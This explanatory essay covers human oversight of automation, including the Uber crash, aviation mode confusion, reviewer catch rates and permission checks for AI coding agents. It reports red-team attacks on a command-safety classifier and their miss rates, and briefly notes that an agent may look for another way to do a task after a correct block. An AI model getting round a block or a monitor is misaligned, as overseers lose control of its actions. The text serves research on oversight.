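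The National Transportation Safety Board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors at Uber, including poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective supervision of drivers and no adequate measures against their growing complacency. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months before the crash, and it seldom reviewed video from the driver-facing camera. The board also noted that Arizona's oversight of testing was weak, and that Herzberg was impaired and had crossed outside a crosswalk.

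Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Elish's idea fits the court outcome better than the crash. Vasquez was the only person to face criminal charges, although Uber's managers had chosen the one-second delay, the disabled automatic brakes and the single driver. But she could change what the car did, so she was not a token human in that sense. She had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, her whole job was to watch, and she broke the company's rules on phones. A driver who had kept her eyes on the road and still missed Herzberg in the dark would be a much clearer case.

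Uber's safety driver could control the car only if she stayed alert, alone, through long drives in which she seldom had to intervene, and research on vigilance predicts that people do this badly. Uber could have foreseen such lapses and had the means to detect them. She deserved her share of the blame for streaming a show, but this is a reason to think the blame was shared unevenly.

Data protection law instead holds the organisation responsible. The Dutch authority fined Uber as a company for deactivating drivers without review, and a UK employer is answerable to the ICO if its hiring manager rubber-stamps rejections. The ICO also holds that an organisation keeps its responsibility when it lets an AI agent run an advertising campaign. But none of these rules prevents an employer from disciplining the person who clicked "reject".

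## Design, training and review rules that help

Courts and regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong, but designers and employers can act earlier. Aircraft makers, airlines and researchers have worked on automation surprises for decades, and their remedies target the conditions that Woods and Sarter identified: systems that act without an immediately preceding instruction, gaps in users' mental models, and weak feedback. Token review needs other remedies, because a better display won't help a reviewer who has stopped reading.

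### Fewer and simpler modes

Removing modes and the rules for moving between them reduces gaps in pilots' mental models, because pilots have less to learn. A typical airliner has about 25 modes for controlling thrust, direction and height, according to Boeing researchers quoted in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008). The rules for moving between modes can be even harder to learn than the modes. *Reducing mode errors through design* (Aviation Today, 2005) describes a study of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 airliner, which had 289 rules for changing between vertical modes. The pilots' training material covered fewer than half of them.

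Boeing researchers designed a system from scratch that needed only seven modes for everything from taxiing to landing. Its display described the flight path in words such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN", so pilots did not have to remember the rules behind a mode's name. Mumaw (2021) reports in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* that a handful of redesigns have removed or reduced pilots' confusion and errors. Yet the interfaces of the newest airliners had changed little, which Mumaw attributes to the cost of training, the risk that regulators might not certify a new design, and airlines' wish to let pilots fly related aircraft on a single qualification.

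It is also hard to agree on which modes to remove. Woods and Sarter found that airlines taught different sets of "basic" modes, so one airline may depend on a mode that another never uses. Woods and Sarter gave high priority to simplifying indirect mode changes, which cause trouble however many modes there are.

A vendor can change a coding agent's modes in an ordinary software update. One useful rule would be that any action checked by a person or a classifier in a looser mode is also checked in a stricter one. Claude Code breaks this rule when a user has an old allow rule for Python, because a Python script then runs unchecked in manual mode, the stricter mode, but goes to the classifier in auto mode.

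Suspending broad allow rules in manual mode as well would remove the problem, but this proposal is untested and would bring back prompts that users wrote the rules to avoid. A vendor could also use a model checker to search for other violations before each release. Rosenkrans describes such an analysis of a simplified flight guidance system for a regional jet. The analysis covered only part of the design but found hidden modes, ignored inputs and unintended side effects.

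### Displays that show the next change

In 2007 the first officer of a DC-9 cruising at 34,000 feet accidentally switched the autopilot from holding altitude to climbing while cleaning its panel with a wet wipe. Neither pilot noticed until an alert sounded at 34,250 feet. The alert responded to the aircraft's altitude, not to the mode change that had caused the climb. Rosenkrans took the case from the captain's report.

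Cockpit displays usually mark a mode change by briefly drawing a box around the new mode. In Boeing's research, pilots still missed 30 to 40 per cent of these changes. Woods and Sarter doubted that small adjustments to such displays would help much. They wanted displays that draw attention to changes, show what should happen next and when, and let pilots see at a glance if something is wrong. Their example of a good display was the moving map, which shows where the aircraft is heading. An equivalent for vertical modes is harder to design because it also has to show height and time.

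Mumaw's proposed "interpreter" display would show in simple graphics what the automation is doing and what it will do next. It is an extra screen for existing cockpits, so it doesn't require replacing the whole interface. Mumaw reports only early evaluation work, so the display's effect on surprises in ordinary flying is unknown.

Researchers have better measurements for alerts that pilots can feel. In a simulator experiment by Nadine Sarter and Aaron Sklar, one group of pilots received only visual signals when the automation changed status, another felt a vibration on the wrist, and a third received both. According to Ohio State News' *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots*, pilots with only visual signals noticed 83 per cent of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all. In one case the vibration cut the response time from about five seconds to two. The journal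 article, *Good vibrations*, reports that the vibrations did not interfere with visual tasks. However, pilots sometimes missed a vibration when moving the controls with that arm.

Woods and Sarter warned that a sound for every automatic control movement could distract pilots from more serious tasks. The FAA's guidance recommends considering an alert when the autopilot is working unusually hard, for instance to counteract ice on a wing. Some specialists call this "bark before bite", because the alert comes before the autopilot disconnects.

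An AI agent's software could follow the same principle by announcing changes that affect which actions run unchecked. Before compaction, it could list the limits the user has typed and offer to save them as deny rules. When the user leaves auto mode, it could list the broad allow rules that will apply again. After two blocks in a row, it could warn that one more will bring back manual approval. These are untested proposals, and each adds a notice that users may learn to ignore. A vendor could test them as Sarter and Sklar tested vibrations, by measuring how many users notice a change and how quickly they respond.

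### Consent before a change or a veto after it

Aviation researchers call it management by consent when a person in the loop approves each change beforehand, and management by exception when a person on the loop can veto it. Management by consent addresses the problem of systems that act without an immediately preceding instruction, because nothing changes until someone agrees.

Autopilots often warn pilots only after disconnecting, which can leave a busy crew suddenly flying by hand. AVweb's *Safety Researchers Suggest Autopilot Redesign* reports a proposal, based on an analysis of crashes in 2009, to make the autopilot get the pilot's acknowledgment before it disconnects. The researchers considered the technology available and affordable. Such a system would still need a rule for when nobody answers, since an autopilot that has lost essential data may be unable to keep flying while it waits.

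People can consent to an automated action without understanding what they are agreeing to. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, in which either the instruction had incompatible goals or the automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed these conflicts and allowed the action, especially under time pressure. They had the most difficulty with the automation's mistakes, which they were most likely to miss when it did more than they expected.

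A veto has a different weakness, because the supervisor has to decide when to use it. Intervening early may stop an action that would have turned out well, but waiting for clear evidence leaves less time to act. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this dilemma in a plan to let aircraft choose more of their own routes while air traffic controllers dealt with exceptions. The advantage of a veto is speed, which can be decisive. For example, the National Academies committee describes a system in US Air Force fighters that takes control when a crash into the ground is imminent. It has saved several lives, although it may make pilots complacent.

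A reasonable rule is for AI agents to ask for consent before actions that are hard to undo, and to allow a veto when there is time to reverse the action. The consent prompt should list any effects beyond what the user requested, since the pilots Olson and Sarter studied were worst at noticing these. If a user asks an agent to delete an old account and the command would also delete that customer's invoices, the prompt should mention the invoices. Software that examines the command should produce the list, because the agent's description may leave something out. Approving one action should not also change the mode, as it does when a user's approval restarts auto mode in Claude Code. The findings on pilots support the aim of these rules, but the rules are untested.

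### Training for unusual cases

Designers cannot remove every complicated rule, so users still have to learn some of them. Instructors told Woods and Sarter that they relied more than they liked on recipes, which are fixed steps for common tasks. Recipes are quick to teach and keep beginners from being overwhelmed, but they help little in situations they don't fit. When airlines leave pilots to learn the rest on the job, pilots may have to learn the most complicated parts alone.

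Woods and Sarter recommended letting pilots explore the automation throughout their careers, under a wide range of conditions. Pilots can do this in full simulators or in cheaper devices that reproduce part of the cockpit. This would address gaps in their mental models and inert knowledge, since they would practise using what they know in realistic situations. But the recommendation rests on interviews and on gaps found in simulator studies, not on a comparison between pilots trained this way and others.

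More direct evidence supports a related measure, having people do an automated task by hand from time to time. The National Academies' committee cites studies in which this improved people's engagement, performance with the system and retention of skills. The main drawback is the time it takes. Woods and Sarter found that when training methods improved, economic pressure led airlines to reach the same standard faster instead of aiming for a higher one.

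An AI vendor could offer a practice project with nothing valuable in it. Users could fill the conversation until compaction removed a limit, trigger three blocks in a row, or write a broad allow rule and then leave auto mode. Before trying the next command, they would predict whether it would run. This proposal is also untested. It would cost far less than a flight simulator, but users would have to repeat some exercises whenever an update changed the rules. It could teach them how permissions work, but not what an agent might try.

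### Fewer approvals and better evidence

To prevent token review, Mitchell and colleagues recommend treating experts' attention as a scarce resource. An organisation would decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, and the agent would finish a logical unit of work before the user reviewed the changes together. Suppose a developer has 1,000 seconds a day, or about 17 minutes, for approvals. They could give 10 seconds to each of a hundred separate prompts, or 200 seconds to each of five batches, which would give them time to see how one change affects another.

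Reviewing finished work in batches suits edits to files that the user can easily restore, but actions that cannot be undone, such as deletions from a live database, need separate approval beforehand. A dangerous line may also be harder to spot among several hundred harmless ones. The high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code is encouraging, but it does not show that people catch a larger share of problems when they review larger decisions.

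Reviewers also need evidence other than the agent's own account. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking agents' summaries against the raw logs of their actions. Software can do some of this checking before the reviewer starts, for example by running the tests itself and listing every changed file. It could also highlight actions missing from the agent's report, so the reviewer wouldn't have to read the whole log. An organisation has to pay for building these checks and for the time reviewers spend on the results.

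Employers can protect that time by basing quotas on how long a careful review takes. At three minutes per case, a reviewer can handle 120 cases in six hours. The South African reviewer with 847 applications would need more than 42 hours. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long-running work. They would remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and would keep the overseer separate from anyone who benefits from an approval.

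That separation is difficult when the user of an agent is also its overseer, but a company could require a colleague's approval for the few irreversible actions. The reviewer should have authority to stop the whole process as well as reject a single output, and should face no penalty for a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into other kinds of automation and report no trials of these rules with people who oversee agents, so an employer that adopts the rules needs to measure whether they work.

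### Planted cases and the catch rate

A team can test a reviewer by planting known errors among the real outputs and counting how many the reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues call these "canaries". The errors have to be harmless even if the reviewer approves them, as they were in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers.

Suppose an employer wants to know whether a reviewer catches 14 per cent of errors, about the rate in that study, or 50 per cent. If the reviewer catches each planted error independently with probability *c*, the chance of catching exactly *k* out of *n* is

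*n*! / [*k*! (*n* − *k*)!] × *c*ᵏ (1 − *c*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The employer sets a pass mark and adds up these chances to find how often each kind of reviewer would be misjudged.

| Planted errors | Catches needed to pass | Chance that a 14% reviewer passes | Chance that a 50% reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 15% | 19% |
| 10 | 4 | 4% | 17% |
| 18 | 6 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 9 | 2% | 1% |

Eighteen is the smallest number that keeps both chances below 5 per cent. If the reviewer misses the first five, the employer need not wait for the other 13, because a reviewer with a 50 per cent catch rate would miss all five only once in 32 times.

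Eighteen cases are enough to distinguish two very different reviewers but too few to measure a catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 6 of the 18, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 59 per cent. Distinguishing 40 per cent from 50 per cent with similar confidence would take about 265 cases. An employer could reach that number by combining results from many reviewers, but this would measure the group's catch rate rather than any one person's.

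If one in every 100 decisions contains a planted error, a test with 18 errors takes 1,800 decisions. Planting errors more often would shorten the test but could inflate the measured catch rate. The planted errors should vary in difficulty as real ones do. The employer also has to check for false overrides, where a reviewer rejects a correct output.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the results to judge performance. Reviewers might then learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss planted errors a break, a different task or retraining.

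### Auditing agreements as well as overrides

An employer can also have a second person re-examine past decisions. This audit needs to include cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI system, because those contain all the errors the reviewer missed. Auditors may be inclined to check only the overrides, since there are few of them and each records a disagreement.

In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, the weaker reviewer overrode 68 machine decisions that were wrong and 95 that were correct. An audit of these 163 overrides would find the 95 false ones but none of the 432 machine errors that the reviewer accepted. A random sample of 200 of the 9,837 agreements would contain about nine of those errors.

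The two audits together also give an estimate of the catch rate. If 9 of the 200 sampled agreements are wrong, the reviewer probably missed about 443 errors in all. That makes the catch rate about 68 / (68 + 443), or 13 per cent, close to the true 13.6 per cent. This method uses real errors, so nobody has to invent convincing ones. However, it depends on an auditor who can recognise the errors and has not also accepted the machine's answer.

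### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Mitchell and colleagues recommend cognitive forcing, in which reviewers record their own answer before seeing the AI's, but note that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. In the heart-sound trial, cognitive forcing did not help physicians when the AI was failing.

Recording first answers can still show an employer why reviewers fail. Suppose the AI is wrong in 100 cases, and a reviewer's first answer is right in 70 of them but the final answer is right in only 50. The reviewer recognises most of the errors but defers to the AI in at least 20 cases. More training in the subject would do little to prevent those 20 mistakes. If the first answer had been right in only 50 cases, the reviewer would need better information or more skill.

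An employer could send each disagreement between a reviewer and the AI to a second reviewer who has not seen the AI's answer. This proposal is untested, but it would keep the first reviewer's loss of confidence from settling the case. It would also take extra time, and deciding before seeing the AI's answer already takes about as long as working without the AI. An employer might therefore use the procedure only for high-stakes decisions and a random sample of the rest.

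### Supporting the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should give overseers' needs as much importance as an agent's capabilities. Otherwise, they warn, training on careless approvals could also make the agents worse, because it would favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make the next review more superficial. Better support for overseers would therefore protect the training data as well as the decision under review.

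The results from Anthropic's testers are a serious problem for this position. Even if better working conditions tripled their catch rate, it would reach only 41 per cent, less than half the classifier's 89 per cent. Mitchell and colleagues do not address that comparison directly, but they respond to a broader claim that better-aligned AI will make human oversight obsolete. They say this depends on future advances, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now.

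They also include automated checks for properties that require no judgement, so that people do not have to do all the checking. They argue that several methods have to work together. Planted errors, audits and scheduled breaks, for instance, can still help when an overseer's judgement has declined.

### Automating routine approvals

Anthropic wants an automated check to handle routine approvals, with people reviewing high-stakes changes themselves. Part of its case is that users turn off permission prompts when they get too many. By June 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had either bypassed permissions or turned off future prompts for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, so many users would have had no check without an automated one.

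Automated checks also make mistakes. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks designed to find its weaknesses. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught. So an update can improve a check overall and still surprise a user who relied on it to stop a particular action.

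A correct block can also surprise the user, because the agent may look for another way to do the task or the software may start asking for approvals again. At Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, about 10 per cent of sessions since mid-May included a block. If one block in ten surprised the user (an invented figure), users would be surprised about once every 100 sessions, close to the Dutch pilots' estimated rate of once every 110 flights.

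Anthropic replies that auto mode should be compared with manual approval, which missed far more dangerous commands in the company's study. Anthropic does not claim that auto mode removes all risk. Clear notices could reduce some surprises. But users who seldom review commands may lose the ability to judge them, just when Anthropic expects them to decide on the most consequential ones. Occasional manual work and planted errors would therefore still be useful.

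### Removing the person where AI performs better

In their August 2026 JAMA essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that AI working alone is likely to provide better care than doctors, or doctors with AI, in tasks such as diagnosis and recommending treatment. They say that once the AI is consistently better than the doctor, a doctor who corrects it will probably make the results worse.

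*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9 per cent for 20 physicians who reviewed 302 of them. It also cites a randomised trial in which diabetes patients using a voice-based AI reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. A review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform medical AI alone.

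Emanuel told Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026) that doctors correcting an AI that is right 99.9 per cent of the time could introduce more errors than they remove. At that accuracy, if doctors catch half of the AI's errors, their review reduces the total only if they wrongly override fewer than about 1 in 2,000 correct answers. But the 99.9 per cent figure was hypothetical, and this calculation treats all errors as equally harmful.

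The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop". Ranji objects more specifically in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that better performance on separate tasks does not necessarily make patients healthier. Much of the evidence also comes from simulated patients. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics where AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

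The Kenyan trial tested AI that supported clinicians, so it does not show what AI would achieve alone. Emanuel agrees that few studies have taken place in real clinics. He wants more, and says the lack of regulatory, liability and payment rules is holding them back. Two of his co-authors have financial interests in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs the virtual care company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. These interests do not make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to want independent trials.

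People could still oversee an AI system if doctors were removed from individual decisions. Gaube and colleagues distinguish correcting single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people monitor results across many cases and change or retrain the system when its performance declines. A hospital could stop asking doctors to approve each diagnosis and still have specialists audit a sample.

Emanuel accepts that hospitals would also need doctors skilled enough to work without AI during a power cut or cyberattack. If those doctors no longer made routine diagnoses, hospitals would have to give them regular practice, which Bainbridge argued that operators of highly reliable plants also need.
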